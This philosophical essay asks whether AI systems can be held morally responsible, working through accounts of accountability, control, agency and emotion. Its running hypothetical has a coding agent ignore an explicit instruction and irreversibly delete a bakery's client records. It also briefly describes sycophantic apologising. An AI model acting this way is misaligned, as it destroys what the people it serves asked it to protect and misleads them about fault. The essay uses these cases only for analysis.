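# Can AI systems be held accountable? Responsibility, admitting error and social standing

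## What does it mean to hold someone responsible?

A person is morally responsible for an act when their relation to it makes praise or blame appropriate. Legal responsibility, which often but not always accompanies moral responsibility, exposes a person to conviction or a claim for money. Philosophers and lawyers developed both ideas for human adults, and lawyers extended much of legal responsibility to companies. AI systems are a newer case. An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model (a program that generates text) to answer users in conversation. An AI agent is an assistant that also acts, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. After an error, these systems often produce the words a person would use to take the blame. It is unclear whether anyone has then taken it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

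An invented case helps to separate them. A bookkeeping firm gives a coding agent access to its database and asks it to clear out old test files but leave client records alone. The agent runs a command that deletes three years of records belonging to one of the firm's clients, a bakery, and there is no backup. It then writes, "I'm sorry, that was my mistake." The firm is the deployer, the company or person that puts the system to use. The company that made the model is the developer.

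Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to assign. The agent's command removed the records, so the agent caused the loss. The employee who let it delete files and whoever neglected to set up a backup also helped cause it. These causal facts don't settle who is at fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person who flips a switch causes an explosion despite having no reason to expect one.

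In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, to show how many things the word "responsible" can mean. The captain insists that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court finds him responsible for his negligence, a civil court holds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is also morally responsible for the deaths. Besides causal responsibility and legal liability, Hart distinguished the responsibility that comes with a role, such as captain or mother, and the capacities someone needs before others can hold them responsible.

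The firm is responsible for the bakery's records by role, and so is the employee who ran the job. The developer has its own duties to the people who use its product. A role in Hart's sense brings with it other people's readiness to hold its occupant to account, so saying that guarding the records was also the agent's job assumes what is in dispute. In law, the bakery would claim against the firm, and the firm might try to recover the money from the developer, depending on the contract and the country. Neither could successfully sue the agent, because it lacks legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in law.

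Moral responsibility is harder to assign. The employee may be to blame for allowing deletions with no backup, and the developer may be to blame if it knew that its model tended to override such instructions. If they all took reasonable care, the loss may leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible although no one fairly can be. The agent, meanwhile, appears to have taken the blame itself.

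### Three senses of moral responsibility

Even within morality, an act can belong to someone in more than one way. In an example of Susan Wolf's, a sadistic dictator raises JoJo to be a tyrant like himself. JoJo tortures his subjects, wants to do it, and is happy to be someone who wants to. His acts express his values about as fully as acts can. But Wolf argued that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his acts are wrong.

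According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson replied to Wolf by separating two senses of responsibility. An agent is responsible in the first sense, attributability, when an act expresses its own character, values or aims. JoJo is responsible in this sense, and Watson did not think this trivial, since such an act shows what someone fundamentally cares about. An agent is responsible in the second sense, accountability, when others may make demands on it and blame or sanction it for not meeting them. Because blame and sanctions hurt, accountability raises a question of fairness that attributability does not, and JoJo's upbringing is relevant to that question.

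David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory of responsibility needs a third sense, answerability, between attributability and accountability. An agent is answerable when others can ask for its reasons and it can give them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for other people, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another.

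Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, uses Shoemaker's example of the psychopath. People hold a psychopath's cruelty against his character and expect him to be able to explain it, so attributability and answerability apply. But he is not accountable, because he cannot appreciate what his victims object to, and resentment may therefore be misplaced. Tollon also describes a considerate partner who comes under heavy strain at work and shouts. The outburst does not show what she stands for, so attributability fails, but she can still explain it and presumably still owes an apology. In a hypothetical failure of answerability, a woman keeps lending money to a brother who has cheated her for years. She agrees that every reason counts against it and can say only that he is her brother. The loyalty is still plainly hers, and her children may fairly resent going short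 because of it.

Not everyone accepts the division. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) defended a single unified account. Philosophers known as attributionists hold that a person can be blamed for an act as long as it properly reflects their judgements. On their view, JoJo is blameworthy despite his blind spot. If they are right, an AI system with evaluative judgements of its own could be open to blame even if it couldn't grasp why its act was wrong. If Watson and Shoemaker are right, such a system could be responsible in one sense and not in the others, so it would be a mistake to answer "is it responsible?" with a plain yes or no.

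### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Accountability involves demands, and most recent work on those demands goes back to P. F. Strawson's British Academy lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson was addressing an old dispute over whether blame makes sense if earlier causes determine everything people do. One side defended blame as a useful way to regulate behaviour. Strawson thought this was the wrong sort of defence because it leaves out how people actually feel when others wrong them.

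In Strawson's example, if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt will make me resent him to any great degree. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and similar responses "reactive attitudes". They respond to the will people show one another, and they reflect a demand for some degree of goodwill or regard. The victim's resentment has counterparts in the indignation a bystander feels on the victim's behalf and the guilt or remorse the wrongdoer feels. Strawson doubted that a recognisable human being could have one of these three fully developed with no trace of the others.

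He also said that to ask for forgiveness is partly to acknowledge that one's action showed an attitude that others could properly resent, and partly to repudiate that attitude. In the case of the deleted records, the agent wrote that it was sorry, but it is far from obvious that it had any attitude towards the bakery that it could now give up.

Resentment can be out of place for two different reasons, usually known by the names Watson later gave them, excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", clears a responsible agent of one act by showing that the injury was compatible with proper regard for the victim. The person remains as open to demands as before. Tollon imagines an air passenger whose neighbour spills a drink on her. The neighbour is excused if turbulence caused the spill, but not if he smirks and pours the drink on her when there is no turbulence.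 An exemption applies when someone is not the kind of agent that can be held responsible, or is not at present. Strawson's examples include small children, people with severe mental illness and, more loosely, someone under great strain who "wasn't himself".

People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those they exempt. They treat the other person as something to manage, train, cure or avoid, and stop addressing demands to him. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote of such a person that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and that one can only pretend to reason with him. People can also take the attitude towards ordinary adults, to escape the strains of a relationship or as an aid to policy, though he thought nobody could keep it up for long.

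In the bookkeeping case, an excuse would be that somebody had mislabelled the bakery's folder as test data. An exemption would be that a coding agent is not the kind of thing that can be blamed, in which case neither the charge nor the apology would make sense. Most people take the objective attitude to software without thinking about it, and a firm that responds to the deletion by cutting the agent's permissions is managing it in Strawson's sense. But the firm can now also type out a complaint and get a coherent reply, which makes it harder to tell whether the firm is reasoning with the agent or only pretending to.

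On Strawson's account, machines cannot be exempted on the popular ground that a program only does what its code and training cause it to do. If determinism is true, people too only do what they are caused to do. Strawson pointed out that we exempt a deranged person because he is incapacitated for ordinary relationships, not because his behaviour in particular has causes. A case for exempting an AI system would have to name a similar incapacity. Tollon attempts this, arguing that AI systems lack cares of their own, cannot form judgements and cannot weigh other people's interests, and so are exempt in all three senses. He was writing before today's assistants existed. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argued to the contrary that existing accounts of responsibility show how people might hold such systems responsible.

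Watson read Strawson as saying that we do not hold people responsible because they independently are, and that our idea of being responsible comes out of the practice of holding people responsible. Critics object that this might put a community's habits of blame beyond criticism. For example, on that reading, a society that took to resenting its AI software might in time make the software responsible. R. Jay Wallace accepts that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but holds that those practices contain norms of fairness that determine whom people may appropriately blame. His version seems more workable, since it leaves room to say that a widespread habit of blaming machines is a mistake.

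### Control, knowledge and the duty to pay

Most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person control what they do and know what they are doing, and excuses mostly work by showing that one of these conditions wasn't met. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on the criminal law, illustrates both with a guest who knocks over a Ming vase in a hallway. If a child ran into him and made him stumble, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, he lacked knowledge. He is not to blame in either case, although he is part of the cause. The knowledge condition also covers what he should have known, so carelessness doesn't excuse him.

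The coding agent meets both conditions on a weak reading, since the instruction was in the text it was working from and nothing outside forced the command on it. A stronger reading requires the agent to understand the instruction and to be able to guide its actions by reasons. The argument about AI systems starts with whether they can meet these stronger requirements.

Having to answer for something also differs from being to blame for it. In another example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, you come home to find your parked car damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You would be wrong to blame me at once, but you can expect an explanation, and can criticise me if I shrug and walk off. I may have swerved to avoid a small boy, which justifies what I did, or my steering may have failed although I maintained the car properly, which excuses it. If I swerved to avoid a snail, or had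 skipped the maintenance, I am to blame. The bakery, like the car's owner, is entitled to an explanation from somebody before anyone has established fault.

A duty to pay does not depend on culpability, or deserving blame, either. A criminal conviction condemns a person as a wrongdoer, so the same paper calls it unjust to convict without fault. It gives the example of a man convicted of being "found drunk in any highway" after police officers had carried him there. Making someone pay for a loss need not condemn them in this way. The law sometimes imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even if one took reasonable care. In many countries, employers must also pay for harm their employees do at work, however careful the employer was. So the bakery might recover its losses from the firm without anyone finding that the firm or the agent did something blameworthy.

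Outside the law, too, people take responsibility for things that aren't their fault. Tollon cites Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we expect him to feel terrible, and perhaps to visit the family. A visit would do something that money alone would not.

### What an assistant would have to be capable of

Whether an assistant belongs with the exempt depends partly on what it is. The developer first trains a language model on a vast amount of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model is good at predicting how a passage continues. It then trains the model on feedback. People or other models rate its answers, or a program checks whether its code runs, and the developer adjusts the settings further to make highly rated output more likely. In use, the model generates its reply piece by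 piece from the conversation, which can include standing instructions, files and the results of its own commands. Its settings normally stay fixed after training, so it does not permanently learn from the conversation. Some products store notes and feed them into later conversations, and a developer may train a later model on old transcripts. Without such notes or training, the agent that wrote "my mistake" would retain nothing about the bakery the next day.

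Accounts of responsibility differ in how much they would ask of such a thing. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that the responsible party is whoever reward and punishment can usefully influence, and by that standard a model that changes under feedback might already come close. Wallace's objection to views of this type is that they leave out the attitudes in blame, which look back at the wrong and at the one who did it. Accounts that keep those attitudes in the picture ask for more, and between them they suggest five requirements:

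- Agency and control: the system acts on aims or reasons that are in some real sense its own, and can guide what it does by them, knowing what it is doing.
- Response to emotion. Someone who expresses resentment or hurt is making a demand, and the system would have to take it as one. Whether it must also feel something is disputed.
- Admission of error, which takes more than producing the sentence. The system would have to identify what it did, accept that it was wrong and give its actual reasons.
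- Ability to bear consequences. Accountability exposes an agent to sanctions, and a debt requires someone who can pay it. The coding agent owns nothing, and it is not clear that anything could count as a loss to it.
- Standing, a recognised position from which one can make and receive claims, blame, apologies and forgiveness. This depends on other people as well as on the system, since the bakery's owner would have to see the agent as something she could forgive.

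## Does an AI system have the control and agency that moral responsibility needs?

Many philosophers think that a company can be an agent even though it has no brain. To explain how, they had to define agency without mentioning biology, so their definitions carry over to software fairly easily. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defined an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, which serve as beliefs, has states that motivate it, which serve as desires or goals, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. His example is someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it.

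The coding agent that deleted the bakery's records seems to meet List's three conditions. It had a listing of the folders, it was working towards a disk with no old test files, and it ran commands that made sense given both. A sceptic could reply that a folder listing isn't a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system if we can usefully predict what it will do, across many situations, by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For List, a system is an agent if it meets these conditions, and successful prediction is only good evidence that it does. So on his view, the coding agent might have nothing inside it that works as a goal, even if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has one.

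Agency in this sense is not enough for responsibility, since a dog that eats a birthday cake has it too. List therefore adds further conditions, adapted from his work with Philip Pettit on groups, for an entity to be "fit to be held responsible":

- Moral agency: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
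- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

Well-organised companies can meet these conditions, List argues, because they have procedures for deciding what is permissible and for acting on the decision. Outsiders can challenge a company with moral reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". The conditions don't depend on what an entity is made of, so List concludes that electronic hardware is no barrier in principle and that whether a given system qualifies is an empirical question. He says we can't hold something responsible just because no human is much to blame. A hurricane that does enormous damage, for example, is still not responsible for it. He also denies that responsibility for an AI system's acts must always trace back to the people who made it, since parents help to make their children who they are but don't normally answer for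 what those children do as adults.

List wrote that existing systems did not yet qualify, and his examples were mostly things like driverless cars and trading software. Today's assistants seem to have one ability he cared about, conversability, though it may be a good imitation. When the firm objects on moral grounds to a coding agent's plan, the agent will often give a relevant reply and a different plan. List acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison with companies has a weakness, because a company may respond to reasons only through its human members, and an AI system has no such members. He answers that what matters is whether the whole responds to reasons, however it does so. This seems right, but it means that the existence of responsible companies shows only that something non-human could qualify, and gives no evidence that a language model does.

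### Would it have acted otherwise?

List leaves control fairly undefined. The best-known attempt to define it is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) gives the example of a driver who turns right in the normal way, not knowing that a steering fault would have sent the car right whatever he did. The driver couldn't have made the car go left, but he did guide it to the right for his own reasons. Fischer thinks this "guidance control" is the kind that responsibility requires.

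To find out whether someone had the control that moral responsibility needs, we hold fixed the kind of process that led to the act and ask what that process would have produced if there had been good reason to act differently. Fischer separates recognising a reason from reacting to it, and some of the reasons must be moral. In their 1998 book, he and Ravizza require the agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. Their requirement for reacting is weaker: in at least one possible situation, the same process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Someone who knows an act is wrong and does it anyway can therefore still have the necessary control.

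The coding agent had a sufficient reason to leave the bakery's records alone, because the firm had told it to, but it deleted them. This doesn't show that it lacked control, any more than breaking a promise shows that a person did. To judge whether it had control, we need to know what it would have done in other circumstances. With a person, we mostly have to guess, but the firm could build a dummy folder, give the same model the same tools and instructions, and change one thing at a time. In one version, the folder could contain a note about the bakery's upcoming tax inspection. In another, the employee could say that there is no backup. The firm would also have to change things that aren't reasons, such as sentence order or capitalization, and repeat each version many times, because the output varies from run to run.

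The agent passes a large part of the test if deletions become rare when it has a good reason to stop, and stay equally common when only the typography changes. If it stops at the word "client" but carries on when the same fact is worded differently, it is responding to the word rather than the reason. If its working notes identify the folder as client data just before it deletes the folder, it has recognised the reason, at least in form, but failed to act on it. A current coding agent would probably do well in the plain cases, since developers train it to follow instructions of this sort. Cases where nobody has pointed out the moral reason are more informative, but it is harder to guess how the agent would do in them.

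The test faces a problem with language models that rarely arises with people. An employee who learns a new fact still reasons in the same way as before. A language model takes in facts and standing instructions as one stream of text, and a line in that text can make a cautious assistant reckless. So it is not always clear whether a changed prompt has given the same process a new reason or produced a different process.

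Fischer also requires that the process be the agent's own, since somebody could install a reasons-responsive process in a person by secretly stimulating his brain. On his account, people make a process their own by taking responsibility for what they do when they act from it, which involves certain beliefs about their own agency and its effects on the world. Fischer adds that merely saying the right things does not count. We would expect an agent that had taken responsibility to say "that was my mistake", as the coding agent did, but on this account the statement matters only if it expresses such beliefs. Fischer concedes that many philosophers dislike this part of the theory, and says he could give it up and keep his main claims.

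### Moral action without responsibility

One could also grant machines a form of moral agency without holding them blameworthy, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). According to Courtenage's *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), they held that artificial agents can be sources of moral action because they interact with their surroundings, adapt, and could have chosen differently. On this view, nobody can properly blame such agents, because they lack the psychology that blame presupposes. In the bookkeeping case, the deletion would be a bad act, and the coding agent would be its source. The firm could say so and cut the agent's permissions, but it would be a mistake to resent the agent.

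This describes quite well what a sensible firm would do, but it is less clear how much it adds to saying that the agent's command destroyed the records and that this was bad. Floridi and Sanders would say that a flood in the office is different because a flood doesn't adapt and couldn't have chosen otherwise. But by "could have chosen otherwise" they partly mean that the system is not deterministic. Courtenage objects that reaching an outcome by chance doesn't make it intended. A man who rolls a die to decide between a harmless act and a harmful one is responsible because he chose to leave the decision to chance, whereas the machine's designers made that choice for it. This objection doesn't undermine the claim that machines can be sources of harm worth judging in moral terms, but it does mean that randomness gives no support to the further claim that they are responsible.

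### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, after which the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems that work this way cannot be morally responsible. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that bears commitments. The agent can answer for an act, justify it or disown it.
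2. Such agency requires that the agent's states mean something to the agent itself, and that it can take its acts as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither of the things named in step 2.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet explains step 2 with a thermometer. Its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls the first kind of meaning derived and the second intrinsic. He supports step 4 by saying that the models learn statistical regularities in text and that their answers vary by chance,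 not because they weigh alternatives. He says the same of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers before replying, because each step comes from the same process.

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a decision, but sampling matters very little to the argument. One of the methods he lists always takes the most probable piece of text and involves no chance. If sampling were the barrier to responsibility, a developer could remove that barrier by changing a setting, and presumably neither Keshet nor his critics believe that. His account of training is also incomplete for current assistants. He writes that training never uses sampling, which is true of the first stage, but in later training on feedback the model commonly generates the answers itself. An assistant's parameters therefore reflect which answers succeeded as well as what people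 tend to write. This does not prove that the assistant has commitments, but Keshet cannot rule them out by pointing to the first stage alone.

A more general difficulty is that a low-level description can leave out an agent's reasons. The firm's employee could have reasons even though a description of her purely in terms of nerve cells firing, with some chance involved, would not mention them. Likewise, a program's drawing text from a probability distribution does not by itself show that reasons don't guide what the system does. That conclusion needs the further premise that no such process can be guided by reasons. Keshet considers the objection that responsiveness to reasons might be all the control an agent needs, and replies that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern these models. On Fischer's account, we would test that by varying the reasons and seeing how the system responds,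 and a statistical process could pass the test. Fischer wanted a theory on which we would still be responsible if we discovered that the laws of nature hold with 99 per cent probability instead of 100.

The argument therefore depends on the claim about intrinsic meaning. Keshet takes this claim largely from John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a system cannot understand anything merely by manipulating symbols according to rules. Functionalists disagree because they hold that a state's causal role makes it a belief or a desire, whatever the state is made of. Keshet answers that two systems can have the same inputs and outputs even if the states of only one mean anything to it. That is a good reply to someone who considers only behaviour, but most functionalists also consider a system's internal organisation. If Searle is right, language models fail step 2 however they generate text, and if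 he is wrong, the fact that they use sampling is not enough to establish the conclusion. Step 2 may also imply that companies cannot be morally responsible, unless their human members can supply the meaning. Whether a state can mean something to a system that feels nothing is a separate question about consciousness.

Keshet's point about commitment seems stronger to me than his point about sampling would suggest, if "commitment" means something one can observe over time.

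He notes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. The firm could check part of this. If the coding agent has said it will ask before deleting anything, the firm could test whether that still affects what the agent does an hour later, and whether the agent notices a conflict without a reminder. An agent may manage this within one conversation. But if the product keeps no notes between conversations, what the agent said yesterday cannot affect today's run. That is a serious obstacle to commitment, but it comes from how companies build the product, not from sampling.

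### Designed aims and human upbringing

Courtenage accepts that machines might have something like beliefs, goals and knowledge of harm, but argues that these are not theirs in the way that responsibility requires. A person is not responsible for acting on beliefs and desires that someone else secretly implanted, even if he does exactly what he wants. A machine's designers likewise decide what it will seek and how it will choose, because otherwise they could not be sure that it would serve their purpose. Its design therefore excuses it, and since the excuse would cover everything the machine ever does, it amounts to an exemption from responsibility.

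Courtenage's argument depends on a distinction between limiting someone's options and shaping his will. Suppose one man arranges things so that another can only act in ways that harm a third person. The second man may still be responsible if he genuinely wants to harm the third. He is not responsible if the first man has manipulated him so that he can't conceive of doing anything else. Courtenage thinks design does to machines what this manipulation does to the second man. He thinks this is true even of machines that can rewrite their own code, since the original design governs how they rewrite it. Companies are also designed, through their charters and policies, but he argues that this doesn't excuse them because their members bring a will that the design didn't create.

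The obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) discusses two of Alfred Mele's cases that help to show what difference, if any, it makes when someone else deliberately sets an agent's values or actions. In the first, Beth is a philosopher with a full life and little appetite for work. Her dean has scientists replace her values overnight with those of a driven colleague, and she wakes up enthusiastic about her new routine. In the second, a being called Diana can predict the whole future. She assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, so that he will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie deliberates like anyone else and then performs the act.

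Many people think that Beth is not responsible for how she now lives. One explanation is that the scientists overrode values she already had. This explanation doesn't support Courtenage's argument, because a newly trained model, like a newborn child, had no earlier values to override. On this basis, Fischer holds that Ernie can be responsible although Beth is not. Harry Frankfurt went further and held that responsibility depends on how a person is now, whatever their history. On either view, being designed does not by itself exempt a machine from responsibility.

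Gudmunsen tries to explain why both Beth and Ernie lack responsibility while most people have it. He borrows from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias the idea of an action's causal source, which is roughly the factor that makes the most reliable difference to whether the action happens. He proposes that you are not responsible for an act if its causal source is something another agent did. Diana's work on the egg is the causal source of what Ernie does. Parents rarely have that much control over what their child does. They don't select their child's genes, and their influence competes with chance, inherited drives and the child's own reasoning, so upbringing doesn't usually remove responsibility. But Gudmunsen accepts that a person may not be responsible if a family or cult indoctrinated them from birth, and Wolf's JoJo might be such a case.

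This seems the most promising way to defend the design argument, but it makes the conclusion depend on how tightly developers control what their systems do. Gudmunsen thinks that most artificial systems fail his condition, and he counts even complex machine-learning systems as designed. Yet a language model's settings come from training on the text of a vast number of writers, not from engineers picking them one by one, and it is often hard to say in advance what a given model will do. On Gudmunsen's view, an agent can be the causal source of an act without intending it, so the developer could be the source of the deletion even though it presumably wanted a coding agent that would leave client records alone. But if the deletion depended mainly on a folder name or on how the employee worded the request, the developer's work was probably not its source. The developer's work is more likely to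 be the source of the apology, if the developer trained the model to apologise whenever a user reports an error.

The argument also implies, awkwardly, that a system reliably doing what its developer intended is less responsible than one the developer can't control, because the developer's control is what exempts a system. Courtenage partly allows for this by conceding that a design might be so general that it left a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot built to make people happy that must learn for itself how to do so. He doesn't say how general the design would have to be. General-purpose assistants are closer to that robot than to facial recognition software, his example of a tightly bound design, though developers also train them towards quite specific conduct.

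### Which thing would be responsible?

Suppose the bakery's owner wants to complain to whatever deleted her records. The responsible party must have performed the deletion, had the relevant knowledge and control, and lasted long enough to answer for it. A human employee would be one person who met all these conditions, but with the coding agent there are several candidates, and none obviously meets them all.

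The trained settings, usually called the weights, last longest. But they are a file that does nothing until a computer runs it, and thousands of other conversations may be using the same file. The single conversation is a better candidate for having acted, since it contained the instruction, the command and the apology, though it may have ended before the owner hears of the loss. The firm could have the model continue the transcript a week later, but a different model could continue it too, and it isn't clear that either would be remembering anything.

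Another candidate is the trained character, the pattern of values, habits and manner that recurs across conversations. It suits attributability best, since the deletion may reflect a general tendency to override instructions. But a pattern can't run a command or answer a letter. The last candidate is the product, which combines a model with standing instructions, tools and permissions under a brand name. Customers complain about products, and a product can last for years. But the developer can replace the model inside it overnight. The developer and the deployer also decide most of what the product can do, so a complaint about it easily becomes a complaint about them.

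Keshet similarly writes that these systems lack a unified perspective from which they could endorse or disown what they produce. One reply is that companies are also fragmented. List describes the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody faced legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided that gap, even though no single employee had made all the relevant decisions. A company remains one agent through changes of staff because its structure of records, procedures and offices binds later employees to earlier decisions.

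A developer could give an AI agent some of that structure by keeping one lasting record of what the agent had done and agreed to do, and starting every later conversation from that record. The conversations would then be more like episodes in the life of one agent, and the bakery's owner could address an agent that still had a record of deleting her files. Some products already store notes, though usually for the user's convenience. The objection therefore counts more against many current products than against AI systems as such. But giving the agent information about its earlier acts would not be enough, since a new employee can read a predecessor's file without becoming responsible for what is in it. The record would have to lead the agent to treat those acts as its own, and the firm, which can edit the record, would have to leave it alone.

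## Must a responsible agent be able to feel, and to respond to other people's feelings?

Suppose the bakery's owner, on learning that her records are gone, writes to the coding agent herself. She tells it that she spent three years building up those accounts and asks how it could have done this. The agent replies that it understands how upsetting this must be. An argument that Gary Watson drew out of Strawson's lecture in 1987 suggests that she is complaining to the wrong party, however good the reply is. With its assumption about emotion spelled out, and applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

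1. Blame, in the accountability sense, makes a demand for proper regard.
2. It is fair to address a demand only to someone who can grasp it as a demand.
3. Grasping this demand takes emotional capacities, such as being able to feel for the person one has hurt.
4. So an agent without those capacities is not a fair target of blame, and is exempt.
5. AI systems lack those capacities, so they are exempt.

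Some philosophers doubt step 1, because people blame the dead and strangers who will never hear about it. A defender can answer that such blame still has the form of a demand, just as an unposted letter is still a letter. Step 2 seems right at least for harsh blame. If you berate a man in a language he doesn't speak, you tell him nothing, and if he suffers for it, you have treated him unfairly.

Most of the disagreement about AI concerns step 3. David Shoemaker defended a version of it in 2007, arguing that moral demands properly apply only to agents who can be moved by them through a kind of empathy. Such an agent sees things from the other person's point of view and cares what happens to them. Someone who could work out from a rule book what he owed to others, but was never moved by their suffering, would not qualify.

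### Four things that "responding to emotion" can mean

Step 3 is hard to assess because several different capacities go by the name of responsiveness to emotion. In the bookkeeping case, there are at least four:

- Recognising an emotion: the agent identifies the owner's message as angry, and doesn't take it for a routine query.
- Treating the emotion as evidence that someone was wronged. Her anger gives the agent a reason to check whether the deletion broke an instruction and what it cost her.
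- Being moved to act differently. The agent stops the clean-up job, alerts the firm and asks before it deletes anything else, and it does so because of what happened to her.
- Feeling something, such as guilt.

People can have some of these capacities without the others. A con artist reads distress expertly and exploits it. An insurance claims officer who feels very little that day may still take a widow's distress as a sign that the company has treated her badly, and put the matter right. Someone with severe depression may feel crushing guilt about an act that wronged nobody.

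Recognition is the least demanding of the four. Software could label messages as angry or pleased with fair accuracy well before assistants existed. Treating anger as evidence is harder, because anger can be based on a mistake. If the owner had asked for the deletion herself and forgotten, a good reply would tactfully tell her so. An assistant that apologises to every angry user recognises the anger but doesn't consider what it is evidence of. This would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

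Shoemaker's condition concerns being moved in the right way. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that felt nothing could be moved in that way.

### The case that it takes feeling

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves identically, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that such a creature could not be a moral agent. It would give to charity, keep some promises, break others and say it was sorry, without feeling empathy, remorse or anything else. She argues that algorithms can't be moral agents either, since they are like zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

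Véliz's central claim is that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. If you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, the zombie may step back. But if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but the strain in the stranger's arms would only trigger an instruction, not give the robot a reason to help. Her argument draws on Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that some sentiment has to do so. On her view, a machine without feelings would not value anything, even if it had a list of "values" with a number beside each.

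Véliz requires a moral agent to be sentient, by which she means able to feel pleasure and pain. She leaves open whether moral emotions such as guilt and compassion are also necessary. She doesn't say that the agent must have felt the same pain as the other person, and she accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour.

Some of Véliz's supporting claims are less convincing now. She wrote that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the purposes people built them for. She had in mind systems such as those that target poor people with adverts for worthless college courses. If you asked a current assistant to write those adverts, it might well object to the plan, and it might change its answer if you explained that you were investigating the colleges. An assistant that did this would be responding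 to reasons in its behaviour, whatever lies behind that behaviour.

This doesn't refute the claim about feeling, because Véliz applies it even to a zombie, a perfect behavioural duplicate of a human being that feels nothing. But the argument then can't rely on the clumsiness of existing machines. Someone who thinks that understanding pain means knowing what causes it, how people react to it, why they dread it and what it gives others reason to do will deny that the zombie has missed anything morally important.

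Véliz also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it is not evidence about what the algorithms can understand. A company's directors might also use the company to avoid blame, but few people conclude from this that companies are never responsible.

### The case that it does not

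The most detailed reply is *Moral Agency without Consciousness* by Semler (2025), whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised. Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly one that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that none of the four capacities such an agent needs (intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience.

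Action is the easiest case. On the standard theory, acting intentionally takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and having one of these often feels like nothing. Semler gives the example of someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, though she feels nothing in believing it and may never think about it.

The concept of pain looks like a harder case. Semler (2025) replies in her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, that besides the first-person concept we get from being in pain, we have a third-person concept that we use to think about the pain of others. Someone who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief. She may lack part of it, but nobody has the whole of any concept, and an agent needs only enough of a concept for moral purposes.

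For Semler, responding to reasons requires an agent to notice what is morally relevant, count it for or against an act, and be able to change its decision accordingly. She allows that an agent could learn that someone is in pain by being told, so it does not even need to recognise emotions from faces or tone. For understanding, she uses Alison Hills's account, on which an agent understands why an act is wrong if it grasps how the wrongness depends on the reasons and can use that grasp in new cases. The feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether one has.

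Semler requires that an agent be able to take someone's hurt as a moral reason and act on it, but not that it feel anything. She considers the objection that an agent needs at least some basic sentience to see why hurting people matters, and replies that moral understanding always goes well beyond one's own experience. For example, someone who has only known ordinary sadness can't understand depression by imagining more sadness, and people who have never been refugees can see that being a refugee matters morally.

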